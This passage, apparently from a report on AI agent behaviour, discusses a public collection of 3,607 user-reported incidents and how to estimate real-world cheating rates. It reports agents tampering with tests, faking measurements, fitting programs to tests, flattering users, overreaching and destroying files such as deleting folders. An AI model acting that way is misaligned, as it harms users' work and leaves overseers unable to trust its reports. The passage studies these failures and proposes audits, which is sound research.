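Behaviour in ordinary use would provide the most direct evidence, but good data are scarce. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a public collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and a report could belong to more than one:

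| Category | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Faked measurements | 87 | 2.4% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |

The reports, which nobody has verified, suggest that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Even if reward hacking were rare, most of the complaints would remain, because users more often objected to agents that did too much or destroyed something. Across all categories, the classifier rated 17.1% of incidents as hard to recover from and 3.4% as severe.

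The 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. The collection does not include the number of sessions, so it cannot provide a rate to compare with Gray Swan's. The 217 reports would be about 0.02% of a million sessions, but about 2% of ten thousand. Users also report only what they notice. They are likely to complain about an agent that deletes a folder, but may miss one that fits its program to the tests. Complaints could therefore fall because cheating had become rarer or because it had become harder to see.

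Reviewers could estimate the rate of cheating better by taking a random sample of real sessions, with the users' consent, and comparing each agent's final report with its commands and code. They would need to compare successive models on similar work, because people give harder jobs to more capable agents and cheating is more common on hard tasks. If the cheating rate fell in these sessions as well as on benchmarks, that would be strong evidence of real improvement.
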